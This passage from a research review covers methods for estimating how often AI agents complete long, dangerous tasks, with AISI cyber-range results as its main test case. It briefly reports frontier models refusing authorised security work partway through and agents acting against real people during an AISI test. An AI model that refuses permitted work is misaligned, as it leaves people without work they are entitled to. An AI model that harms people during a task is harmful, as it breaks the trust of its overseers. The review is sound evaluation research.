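But passing a milestone doesn't guarantee a good state either, because the agent's work may contain a hidden mistake or its message history may be long and confusing. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) likewise points out that a mathematical guarantee of a minimum average success rate on separately prepared inputs may not hold for the states that earlier stages produce. An evaluator can check for this by running the same stage from both prepared states and states left by earlier stages, as *SWE-Residual* (2026) does for coding agents.

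Overlooked routes to completing the task make the product of the stage success rates too low, while starting stages from clean states can make it too high. The product alone doesn't show which error is larger.

### Comparing the product with full runs

Peng and colleagues propose measuring the combined error on tasks that the agent sometimes completes. They call the result the horizon residual:

horizon residual = ln(success rate predicted from stages ÷ observed success rate of full runs)

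An agent that makes each of four repairs 80% of the time should make all four in 41% of runs (0.8⁴). If it does so in only 10%, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.4. A positive residual means full runs go worse than the stages suggest, as one would expect when each stage is tested from a clean starting state. A negative residual means they go better, as in the test with outcome grading. The residual doesn't identify the cause of the difference. Peng and colleagues want evaluators to choose the stages, starting states and budgets in advance, and to calculate the prediction before the full runs.

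For a task that the agent has never completed, the observed rate is zero and the formula has no finite value. The evaluator would have to measure the residual on easier tasks of the same kind and assume the hard task has the same residual. This is still better than using the product with no check.

The calculation has to be done task by task, because multiplying stage rates averaged across tasks can give the wrong completion rate. Suppose an agent passes each of two stages with 90% probability on half the tasks and 10% probability on the other half. It completes 81% of the easier tasks and 1% of the harder ones, or 41% overall. The average success rate at each stage is 50%, and multiplying those averages gives only 25%.

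Differences in difficulty also distort comparisons between agents. An agent that reaches the last stage only on easy tasks will have a high success rate there. *Reach or Solve?* (Liu and Qian, 2026) avoids this by letting two agents continue from identical copies of the same state. It compares two versions of a small model in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. One version was trained to imitate demonstrations and the other by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The version trained by reinforcement learning reached states two actions away from success about six times as often as the other, and was also better at finishing from there.

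Its advantage at finishing raised the success rate more when it had also done the first part of the task, because it then reached more states from which either version could finish. Liu and Qian predicted most of this effect by multiplying the separately measured differences in reaching those states and in finishing from them. This gives some support to multiplying stage rates, although the tasks were short and the second stage was only two actions long.

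### From one run to many attempts

The milestone method estimates the chance that a single run succeeds. An attacker's chance over many attempts also depends on how much progress the attacker loses after each failure. If each of two stages succeeds 1 time in 20, an attacker who has to start over after every failure needs an average of 420 stage attempts per success. An attacker who can save the result of the first stage needs an average of only 40, or 20 for each stage. An attacker may still be able to use a stolen password after a later step fails, but may have to start over if the intrusion sets off an alarm.

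Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, work out what this means when the agent fails every attempt at every stage. If a task has k stages with the same small success rate p, the chance of completing it within B stage attempts is roughly

- B × pᵏ if every failure sends the agent back to the start
- (B × p)ᵏ ÷ k! if the agent keeps all its progress, where k! is 1 × 2 × … × k

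Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply their analysis to a four-stage task from the original evaluations. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra had each failed all ten unaided attempts at every stage, from which Phuong and colleagues calculated an upper limit of less than one in 2,700 on the chance that a single run succeeds. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues instead calculate how many stage attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, with 97.5% confidence. The answer is at least 169 if failures erase all progress, but only 10 if they erase none.

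Both limits assume that the agent has no other route and that its success rate in real use never exceeds the rate measured from the prepared states. The stage tests can't confirm either assumption, and a hidden common cause can make the second one false. For example, 10% of targets might be badly protected, with both stages of an attack always working on those targets and never on others. An evaluator who tests each stage on newly chosen targets would measure a 10% success rate for each and predict that 1% of attacks succeed, but 10% would. An agent that learns from its failures would also exceed the limits.

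### Related methods for rare events

Engineers use the same idea to estimate how often a structure or network will fail. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) describes one version, subset simulation, which breaks a rare failure into a series of more frequent events, each contained in the one before. If each event has a 10% chance once the previous one has occurred, multiplying six of these probabilities gives a failure rate of one in a million.

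The intermediate events in such problems are usually levels of a physical quantity. A load can't exceed 100 tonnes without first exceeding 50, so no failure can skip a level. An agent might complete a task without reaching every milestone, so the milestone method can underestimate its success rate even though the mathematics is the same.

Multilevel splitting is closer still to what Højmark and colleagues did. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) explains its simplest form, in which the simulator saves its state whenever a run reaches a new level and starts further runs from there. An adaptive version sets the levels during the simulation by keeping the most advanced runs, a fixed share of the total, in each round. Evaluators then wouldn't have to choose milestones, but they would need a score that ranks unfinished runs by how close they are to success, and partial-progress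 scores often fail to do that. Højmark and colleagues suggest adapting such methods to agents, particularly for tasks that don't divide neatly into milestones.

Most work on language models so far concerns much simpler events. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimates how often a small model outputs one particular token after random text. The probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, and each method could run the model about 65,000 times, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these events even once. Importance sampling, which picks inputs that make the event more likely and then corrects the estimate for that choice, worked best. The other approach, which fits a distribution to the model's internal values and extends it to the rare cases, was less accurate but still better than ordinary sampling.

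*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies adaptive multilevel splitting to the same problem. The method searches among the model's internal values, so some of the cases it finds may not correspond to any real text. It often gave the best estimates when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, an older method did better because its estimates tend to be too high. Someone deciding whether a model is dangerous may well prefer overestimates.

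A few newer methods handle whole answers. Parulekar and Liu mention work by Angell and colleagues on the chance that a model responds harmfully to a given prompt, and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses subset simulation to find rare combinations of prompt and response. None of these methods covers an agent that uses tools over many turns. An evaluator would have to save and copy the entire environment at each level to apply splitting to such an agent. This is simple for a task inside a virtual machine, but may be impossible if the agent uses live websites or messages real people.

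## Measuring how much help the agent needs

If the agent fails every attempt at one stage, the milestone method's product is zero. The evaluator can then help the agent past that stage and record how much help it took. An agent that needs one hint to finish is closer to completing the task than one that needs ten, but only if the hints are about the same size. Most methods don't measure the size of a hint. Phuong and colleagues tried to measure it in bits of information and turn the total into a probability of success.

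### Guidance by subtask

The coarsest form of help is a list of questions that leads the agent through the task. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, took 40 capture-the-flag tasks from professional hacking competitions and split them into subtasks, each with a question and a short answer. In one task, the agent has to get past a website's one-time password check. The first question asks which file contains the account credentials, the second asks which file contains the flaw in the check, and the last asks for the flag. Zhang and colleagues report three scores:

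- Unguided performance is 1 if the agent finds the flag without the questions, and 0 otherwise.
- Subtask performance is the share of questions the agent answers correctly.
- Subtask-guided performance is 1 if the agent finds the flag after working through the questions, and 0 otherwise.

In the password task, GPT-4o answered four of the five questions, including the last, so its subtask performance was 0.8 and its subtask-guided performance was 1. The questions can reveal a lot. For example, GPT-4o failed to name the file with the flaw, but the next question contains that file's name.

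The table gives the 2024 results for five of the eight models, which had one attempt at each task.

| Model | Unguided | Subtask-guided | Share of subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 5.0% | 11.7% |

Guidance raised the scores of four of the eight models and lowered those of three by one task each. The questions may not have caused the drops, because guided agents had only five steps for each subtask, including the last, while unguided agents had 15 for the whole task. OpenAI's o1-preview answered the largest share of the questions but found no more flags with them than without.

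Guidance had a clearer effect on the difficulty of the tasks the agents could solve. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had three attempts and fuller control of the command line, the hardest task it solved unaided had taken the first successful human team 11 minutes. With guidance, it solved one that had taken just over two hours.

Cybench's whole tasks are now too easy for the best models. According to *Section 3*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's cyber results, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview both solved all 35 tasks in the subset that Anthropic ran, and Anthropic no longer considers the benchmark informative about frontier models.

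Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *CTO*, tested models on all 171 subtasks, allowing one attempt of up to five steps at each. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 29.2%, Mistral Large 4 solved 54.4%, and the largest model from his own company, Alias Robotics, solved 56.1%. An older Claude model solves a much larger share of the whole tasks, so the 29.2% probably understates what Opus 5.5 can do. The five-step limit or the scaffold may explain the low score, and so may refusals, since Mayoral-Vilches has seen frontier models stop partway through authorised security work.

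### Counting hints

Another approach is to help the agent only when it gets stuck. In *EscapeBench*, Qian, Han and colleagues (2024) had agents play 36 text versions of escape-room games and gave them a hint whenever they went 50 actions without progress. Every agent finished every game this way, so the number of hints measured how far it was from finishing alone. Without hints, the models of the time got through only about 15% of a game on average. They needed fewer hints when the scaffold kept a list of unsolved problems and made the model think about possible uses of each tool before acting, so the number of hints depends on the scaffold as well as the model.

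*TRACE* (2026), a set of measures for research agents, replaces the count with a share of a golden solution. The evaluator gives the agent the first part of the solution and looks for the smallest share λ that raises its success rate to a chosen target, such as 90%:

λ_min = smallest λ at which the success rate, given the first λ of the solution, reaches the target

For example, if an agent reaches 60% after seeing the first 10 of 20 steps and 92% after seeing the first 14, and 14 is the fewest steps it needs to reach 90%, then λ_min is 14/20, or 0.7.

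If help always starts at the beginning of the task, the score can greatly overstate how much help an agent with one weak spot needs. The agent from earlier that always gets stuck at step nine of ten needs help with only that step, but it has to be shown the first nine steps before it can finish, so its λ_min is 0.9. The erratic agent, which completes each step 70% of the time, can't reach the 90% target even with only one step left, so its λ_min is 1. The two scores are nearly the same, although the first agent lacks only one skill and the second is unreliable at everything.

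### What a written hint reveals

Evaluators can also write a hint about the particular difficulty they expect. In Ahmed and Khalil's lamp-building task, a one-page hint raised GPT-6.1 Sol's mean result from 1.0 to 9.2 lamps. Despite the few trials, the 95% intervals are far apart, with the unhinted interval ending at 2.6 lamps and the hinted one starting at 7.4. Sol also did better with the hint in all ten paired trials on two earlier versions of the simulation.

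The hint reads like notes from a previous manager. It provides local knowledge and also corrects mistakes of judgement. For example, the notes say that earlier managers rejected ready-made stands as too expensive because they compared the price with that of a part instead of the whole budget. GPT-6.1 Sol had made the same mistake without the hint. Ahmed and Khalil compared the whole hint with no hint, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the facts and how much from the advice. Testing the two separately would show whether the agent had lacked information or judgement.

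A hint may also fail because it addresses the wrong problem. Claude Opus 5.5 fell short of nine lamps in 27 of its 30 trials, and in 22 of those it had bought too few stands. The hint warns that stands are scarce but doesn't tell the agent where else to find them. One more sentence saying where might have helped Opus a great deal. A small gain from a hint is therefore only weak evidence that an agent is far from completing the task, though a large gain from a small hint is good evidence that it is close.

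Measuring the gain reliably also takes more than a few trials. Ahmed and Khalil ran Opus in three rounds, each with five trials using the hint and five without it. In the first round, Opus averaged 1.6 lamps both with and without the hint. In the second, it averaged 6.0 with the hint and 1.4 without it.

Hints can help show whether an agent fails because it doesn't know what to do or because it can't do it. The hardest Cybench task, a code-breaking problem, took the first human team to solve it almost 25 hours. The subtasks pointed the models to the right kind of attack, but Zhang and colleagues report that no model could carry it out, so the models were missing more than the idea. When a hint does lead to success, the agent may have been unable to find the idea alone, or it may just have run out of tokens before finding it. An unaided run with a much larger token budget would help show which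 is true.

For dangerous capabilities, it also matters how easily others could get the same help. An expert can write a page of notes in a few hours, and anyone can then copy it. But an expert must be present in every run to give help that depends on what the agent has just done.

### Expert best-of-N

The number of hints says little if one hint names a file and another gives half the solution. Information theory offers a common unit. Telling someone which of 1,024 equally likely options is correct takes ten bits, and telling them which of two is correct takes one. Phuong and colleagues used this idea in expert best-of-N, a method for stages where the agent makes no progress alone:

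1. Each time the agent has to act, sample N possible next actions from the model and remove duplicates.
2. Rank them by the probability the model gives to each.
3. Have an expert go down the list and pick the first one that seems likely to make progress.
4. Charge log₂(i(i + 1)) bits for picking option i, and let the agent continue from there.

The first option costs 1 bit, the second 2.6, the third 3.6 and the tenth 6.8. These costs come from assuming that option i is the right one with probability 1/(i(i + 1)), or a half for the first, a sixth for the second and a twelfth for the third. Over an endless list, these probabilities add up to 1. An event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information, which gives the formula in step 4. Converting the total back gives an estimated chance of unaided success:

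P(task) ≈ 2^(−total bits)

If an expert picks options 1, 3 and 2 in a three-step task, the total is about 7.2 bits and the estimate is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/6, or 0.7%.

This method needs no milestones, and the expert can steer the agent to a success that might otherwise take thousands of runs. But choosing the first option adds one bit even when the agent would have taken a good action anyway. Ten trivial steps therefore add at least ten bits, so the estimated chance of success is at most about 1 in 1,000, although the agent might complete all ten nearly every time.

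Højmark and colleagues tried expert best-of-N on the ten tasks they had used to test milestones. In the easiest, the agent submits the number 1 and then keeps doubling it. The agent succeeded 96% of the time, but the expert best-of-N estimate was 0.4%, which is what the formula gives for eight first choices in a row. On the hardest task, revising a program, the agent succeeded in 3% of runs and the estimate was 0.8%, so the method ranked this task as easier than the doubling task. All ten estimates were too low, even though Højmark and colleagues left out guided runs that failed. Including those runs would have lowered the averages further.

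No conversion from bits to probability can fix this. Suppose the agent needs 4 bits of help on an easy task and 12 on a hard one. If the evaluator adds eight trivial steps to the easy task, such as printing "hello world", both tasks need 12 bits. The agent is still much more likely to complete the easy one, so the conversion would have to assign two very different probabilities to the same number of bits.

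### The flaw in terms of importance sampling

Højmark and colleagues explain the error by comparing the method with importance sampling, which draws samples from a changed distribution q and weights each one to undo the change. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to text by setting f(x) to 1 if the event occurs in text x and to 0 otherwise. The probability of the event is then the average of f under the model's own distribution p, and

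average of f(x) under p = average of w(x) × f(x) under q, with w(x) = p(x) ÷ q(x)

Suppose an agent succeeds once in 1,000 unaided runs, and help raises this to one in two. Each success with help then counts for 0.001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.002. About half the runs with help succeed, so the weighted average is about 0.001, which matches the unaided success rate.

In expert best-of-N, q describes the agent with an expert choosing its actions. At a step where nearly every option is useful, the expert changes almost nothing, so the weight should be close to 1. But the formula never gives more than 50%, so each such step cuts the estimate at least in half. The formula can also give too high a weight. If the top-ranked option is the only useful one and the model chooses it 20% of the time, the formula still gives 50%, because a rank doesn't show how strongly the model prefers an option.

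Correct weights would require knowing how likely the expert is to choose each action, which nobody can easily measure. Even correct weights can give poor estimates if the expert avoids routes that the agent would sometimes take, a problem that *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls under-coverage. Suppose an agent completes a task by the obvious route in 0.1% of unaided runs and by a strange one in 0.9%, for a true success rate of 1%. Guided runs always succeed, but the expert chooses the strange route only once in 1,000 runs. In 100 guided runs, the strange route has a 90% chance of never appearing, which makes the estimate 0.1%. If it appears once, its weight of 9 raises the estimate to about 9%.

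Højmark and colleagues recommended looking at methods that need no expert, such as weighted ensemble sampling. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) have since adapted this method to text in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. All samples come from the original model, but the method regularly moves effort to unfinished texts that seem more likely to lead to the rare event, based on the model's internal values. They report that it gave more efficient and reliable estimates than ordinary sampling on safety-related tasks. Like other splitting methods, it may be hard to apply to agents that use tools.

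### The Expert Completion Ratio

Højmark and his co-workers also proposed a fix that still uses an expert, the Expert Completion Ratio. At each step, the expert reads ten sampled actions, including duplicates, and counts how many make progress. The expert then picks the best one, and the agent continues from there. Multiplying the share of useful actions at each step gives the estimate for the whole task. If 10, 5 and 2 of the ten actions are useful at three successive steps, the estimate is 1 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. Expert best-of-N would give 0.4% if the first useful actions were at positions 1, 2 and 4.

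A small correction treats ten out of ten as 99.8%, so that a perfect count doesn't imply certainty. The table compares the two methods on five of the ten test tasks, with each estimate averaged over three guided runs.

| Task | Expert best-of-N | Expert Completion Ratio | Actual success by final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double a number repeatedly | 0.4% | 98% | 96% |
| Scavenger hunt through folders | 0.4% | 37% | 79% |
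| Calculate with a Fibonacci number | 1.7% | 37% | 29% |
| Calculate volumes of freon | 0.2% | 24% | 91% |
| Revise a program after seeing its output | 0.8% | 0.8% | 3% |

The repair cuts the average error over all ten tasks from 55 percentage points to 20. The milestone method's average error on the same tasks was 14 points, but it used far more runs. The repaired method was also no better than the original on the program revision, the only task the agent rarely solved, so its accuracy for rare successes is almost untested.

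The method depends on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that an action the expert doesn't count can never lead to success. This is false for agents that notice and correct their mistakes, and the error grows with the length of the task, so on long tasks the repaired method can fail in much the same way as the original. If 95% of the options make progress at each of 100 steps and the other 5% only waste a little time, the agent may nearly always succeed, but the estimate is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%.

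The second assumption is that all the useful actions at a step lead to equally good positions. The expert follows only the best one, so later steps may look easier than they are. Suppose five of ten possible first actions are useful, and the next step succeeds 80% of the time after the best one but 20% after each of the other four. The estimate is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, but the true rate is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 16%. The two errors may partly cancel out, but this isn't guaranteed.

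### The probability of a golden solution

Phuong and colleagues had one more method for cases where everything else fails. The evaluator takes a golden solution and calculates how likely the model would be to write exactly that. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so

P(task) ≈ P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₘ | x₁, …, xₘ₋₁)

where x₁ to xₘ are the tokens of the agent's part of the solution, including its written reasoning. Tool outputs and instructions are context for these probabilities and don't add factors of their own. The calculation needs no successful run, although the evaluator does need access to the model's token probabilities.

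The result is a lower bound on the agent's success rate, because it counts only one solution, worded in one particular way. Suppose a solution has 200 tokens and the model gives each a 90% probability. The probability of the whole solution is then about 1 in 1.4 billion, but the agent might still solve the task in most runs with different variable names, commands in a different order or another method. A longer solution makes the bound lower even if the extra text is easy to write. The bound can easily be many orders of magnitude below the true success rate, and there is no way to tell from the bound how large the gap is, so a very low value is no evidence that a model is safe.

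### Choosing a method

The methods differ in how much expert work they need and in whether the result means anything as a probability.

| Method | Cost | Reproducibility | What depends on the expert | Use as a probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtask questions | One set of questions per task | High | How much the questions give away | Success with that guidance |
| Written hint | One page per task and repeated runs | High with the same hint | Whether the hint fits the problem | Success with that hint |
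| Share of a golden solution | One solution and many runs for each share | High | Which solution the agent sees | None, only a share |
| Expert best-of-N | Reading options at every step | Low | Every choice of action | None |
| Expert Completion Ratio | Reading every option at every step | Low | Every count and choice | Rough estimate on short tasks |
| Golden-solution probability | One solution and little computing | High | Which solution the evaluator scores | Lower bound, often far too low |

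For most tasks, written hints seem to give the most useful information for the effort. A result such as "succeeds in 40% of runs with this page of notes" has a clear meaning, another evaluator can repeat the test, and people who know the field can judge who could have written the notes. The result doesn't show how often the agent would succeed without the notes.

Methods in which an expert follows every step take a lot of expert time with current agents. If a run takes 300 actions and the expert spends a minute on each of ten options at each step, one guided run takes 50 hours. Another expert may also judge the options differently, especially in research, where it's often unclear for a long time whether an action was useful.

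A success with step-by-step guidance can show that the agent's unaided success rate is above zero, which a success with a written hint can't. In expert best-of-N and the Expert Completion Ratio, the expert only chooses among actions the model proposed and adds no information to its instructions. A single guided success therefore shows that the unaided agent could take the same path by chance, even if every unaided run has failed.

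## Why completion can arrive suddenly

A model that is only slightly more reliable at each step than its predecessor may finish a task its predecessor never finished, because small differences in reliability compound over a long task.

### How step success compounds

Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and a failed step ends the run. Then

chance of completion = pⁿ

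average steps completed = p + p² + … + pⁿ = p(1 − pⁿ) ÷ (1 − p)

The sum is the chance of completing at least one step, plus the chance of completing at least two, and so on. The table gives calculated values for 32 steps, the length of AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network.

| Success at each step | Steps completed on average | Runs that complete all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.08% |
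| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

When an agent's success rate at each step rises from 80% to 90%, it fails half as often per step, but an evaluator who runs it ten times still has a 71% chance of seeing no completions. A further rise to 98% makes completion more likely than not on a single run. The average number of steps completed rises throughout, so it gives some warning that the agent is getting closer to completing the task.

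Recovering from mistakes has the same effect on the completion rate as making fewer of them. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of passing each step of a 32-step task, and a later version can notice a failure and retry once with the same chance of success. The later version has a 96% chance of passing each step, which raises the completion rate from 0.08% to 27%, although it is no better at any single attempt. For agents that retry, p therefore has to be the chance of eventually passing a step.

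### A constant failure rate

The same reasoning works with time in place of steps. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with the minutes measured by how long a person would take. The success rate on a task of length t is then

P(success) = 0.5^(t ÷ h)

where h is the agent's 50% time horizon. Ord calls h a half-life, by analogy with radioactive decay. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that can do a day's work half the time can do two days' work only a quarter of the time. It doesn't matter whether an hour of work consists of six long steps or sixty short ones.

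The model also predicts how reliable an agent is on shorter tasks. The 80% time horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. METR measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR measured 15. Comparing by eye, Ord found that his curve fitted METR's 170 tasks about as well as METR's own curve, which has an extra parameter. He called for a formal test.

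If the model is right, a given task goes from nearly impossible to routine within a few doublings of the horizon. An agent whose 50% horizon is a quarter of the task's length succeeds 6% of the time, and after two doublings it succeeds 50% of the time. Those two doublings would have taken 14 months at the pace METR had measured when Ord wrote, and would take less time at more recent rates.

People's success rates fall more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate would predict. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would succeed about 0.4% of the time on 12-hour tasks, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He adds that mixing people of different ability would produce the same pattern even if each person had a constant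 failure rate.

### Does the failure rate fall during a task?

In February 2026 Ord changed his mind about agents. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds a parameter k to the model:

P(success) = 0.5^((t ÷ h)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's original formula. As the task goes on, the agent becomes less likely to fail if k is below 1 and more likely to fail if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model, with most around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The table shows how k affects how suddenly completion arrives. Each column follows one task down through successive models, each with twice the time horizon of the one before.

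| Task length compared with the 50% horizon | k = 0.6 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 9% | 0.4% | Practically zero |
| 4 times | 20% | 6% | 0.002% |
| 2 times | 35% | 25% | 6% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Half | 63% | 71% | 84% |

With k at 0.6, the agent would occasionally succeed in repeated runs long before it became reliable, whereas with k at 2, it would almost never succeed until one doubling before it reached a 50% success rate.

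Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that Hamilton's analysis cannot settle the matter. METR's curves show how success varies across tasks, and some tasks are harder than others of the same length. The harder tasks account for most failures at short lengths. As length increases, successes come increasingly from the easier tasks, so the overall curve flattens even if the failure rate within each task is constant or rising. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

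Repeated runs of the same task can help here. With a constant failure rate, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a similar two-hour task. More generally, in Zhao's model, the chance that two runs both succeed at length t equals the chance that one run succeeds at length 2^(1/k) × t. An evaluator can measure both chances and solve for k. In METR's data, Zhao found that k was not clearly below 1 for any model. It was clearly above 1 for all five of the strongest models in the older of METR's two data releases. In the newer release, the median estimate for the strongest models was close to 2, but k was not clearly above 1 for any of them when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people on.

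These results depend on assumptions that the data can't confirm, for example that repeated runs are independent and that long tasks vary in difficulty in the same way as short ones. A value above 1 could also mean either that mistakes accumulate during a task or that tasks become harder for agents faster than they become longer for people. To tell these explanations apart, an evaluator would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths.

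Under both explanations, the average success rate over many tasks can rise slowly while each task goes quickly from almost never solved to almost always solved. Consistent with this, Nguyen and Fithian, cited by Zhao, observed that in 83% of cases in METR's data, an agent's repeated runs at a task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

### Whether the jump comes from the metric

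Researchers had earlier reported abilities that seemed to appear abruptly in larger language models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer et al., 2023) argued that such jumps can come from all-or-nothing metrics, which can hide gradual improvement because they give no credit for a partly right answer. The first table above illustrates this by measuring the same agents in two ways. Between 90% and 98% reliability, the average number of steps rises from 9 to 23, while the completion rate rises from 3% to 52%.

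Small samples make the jump look even sharper. An agent that completes a task 3% of the time usually fails every run in a sample of ten, so a later result of five completions in ten looks like a jump from zero.

One reply is that the all-or-nothing metric is often the one that matters for a dangerous task. An attacker who completes 31 of 32 steps does not control the network, even if the data stolen along the way has some value. Harm can therefore increase suddenly even when skill grows gradually.

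A smoother metric also gives useful warning only if evaluators know how it relates to completion. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results on ExploitBench, a set of 41 weaknesses in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Agents earn partial credit for stages such as causing a crash or gaining control over memory. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 32% and never reached the last stage, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. Evaluators cannot tell from the 32% score whether the next version will reach it on one task or on twenty.

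Schaeffer's argument also can't rule out that some steps really do become possible all at once. If step 17 requires a skill that no current model has, the average number of steps completed also stops rising there, and changing the metric won't make the improvement gradual. Only data on a particular task can show whether this is happening.

### A test on The Last Ones

The Last Ones, AISI's 20-hour simulated attack on a corporate network, is one of the few long tasks with published step counts from before and after the first completion. The network has about 20 machines in four separate parts. The agent starts with access to the network and has to get from reconnaissance to full control. AISI groups the attack's 32 steps under nine milestones, which are named in a chart reproduced in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

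The next table compares three models' results with predictions that assume all steps are equally hard. The predictions come from simple arithmetic on the published averages, not from AISI.

| Model | Average steps | Completed runs | Predicted completion, from the average | Predicted completion, from passed and failed steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 22% | 14% |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 | 25% | 19% |
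| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 22 | 3 of 10 | 46% | 37% |

The fourth column is p raised to the power of 32, where p is the value that gives the observed average. That value is about 95.3% for Opus 4.6 and 97.6% for Mythos Preview. The last column is based on a direct estimate of p. Opus 4.6 passed 160 steps in ten runs and got stuck ten times, so it passed 94.1% of the 170 steps it attempted.

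All six predictions are higher than the observed rates, but ten runs per model are too few to reject them. If Opus 4.6 had a 22% chance of finishing, all ten runs would still fail about 9% of the time. With a 46% chance, Mythos Preview would finish three or fewer of ten runs about a quarter of the time. The averages are also uncertain. Under the equal-step model, a ten-run average for Opus 4.6 would typically be off by about 3.6 steps.

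### Where the runs got stuck

The models completed fewer runs than predicted, and their failed runs suggest why. These runs got further than they would have if all steps were equally hard. Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for 96 of its 220 steps, so its seven failed runs averaged 17.7 steps. Failed runs averaged 16 steps for Opus 4.6 and about 15 for Kimi K3. If all steps were equally hard, these three averages would have been between 11 and 14 steps.

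Hard steps near the middle of the attack would produce this pattern. In the simplest version, every model completes the first 16 steps, passes step 17 with a probability b that differs between models, and then completes the rest. The completion rate is then b, and the average is 16 + 16b steps. Setting b to 0, 0.1 and 0.3 gives averages of 16, 17.6 and 20.8, all within about a step of the observed values for the three models. This explanation fits the data slightly better than the equal-step model, but it is too simple, since runs did not all stop at the same place.

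With equal steps, an average of 16 means that the agent probably already has a small chance of finishing, but with a bottleneck it may have none. The average can then stay at 16 until a later model acquires the missing skill. Even a 5% chance of getting past the bottleneck would raise the average by only 0.8 steps, which is too small to detect in ten runs.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then got stuck. AISI notes that such curves don't show why. The model may have lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or been unable to keep a long plan going. To find out, an evaluator could start it from a prepared state just after step 11. If it then continued easily, the problem would be that step. If it soon got stuck again, the problem would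 probably be more general.

### Later results and the second range

By May 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also finished it in 3 of 10. The improvement between the Mythos Preview versions may be partly luck. If the two were equally good, the newer one would get at least six of the nine completions in their 20 runs about 18% of the time. If the improvement was real, it could have been small, since an increase in p from 96.3% to 98.4% would be enough in the equal-step model. AISI notes that a later version of the same model can change the results noticeably, so an evaluator can't wait for a new model's release before testing again.

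In July, UK AISI and CAISI reported that the most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average, and that the best models had completion rates of 6 and 7 out of 10. If these are the same models, the equal-step model again overestimates the completion rate, predicting about 80%.

Only the newer version of Mythos Preview finished AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. According to AISI, the April version got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the range, so its failure did not show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment, though someone who saw only the zero might easily have thought so.

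Cooling Tower also shows that the difficulty of a step varies between tasks. The newer version finished it in 3 of 10 runs, which corresponds to 84% success per step if its seven steps are equally hard. On The Last Ones, the same version's 6 completions in 10 correspond to 98.4% per step. Applying that rate to Cooling Tower's seven steps would have predicted an 89% completion rate.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents acted against real people during a test, an incident it reported in August. It could resume most of this work by 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). In December it published results for Zero Energy, a harder range that simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. This network has stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route, according to AISI's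 *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its uninterrupted runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

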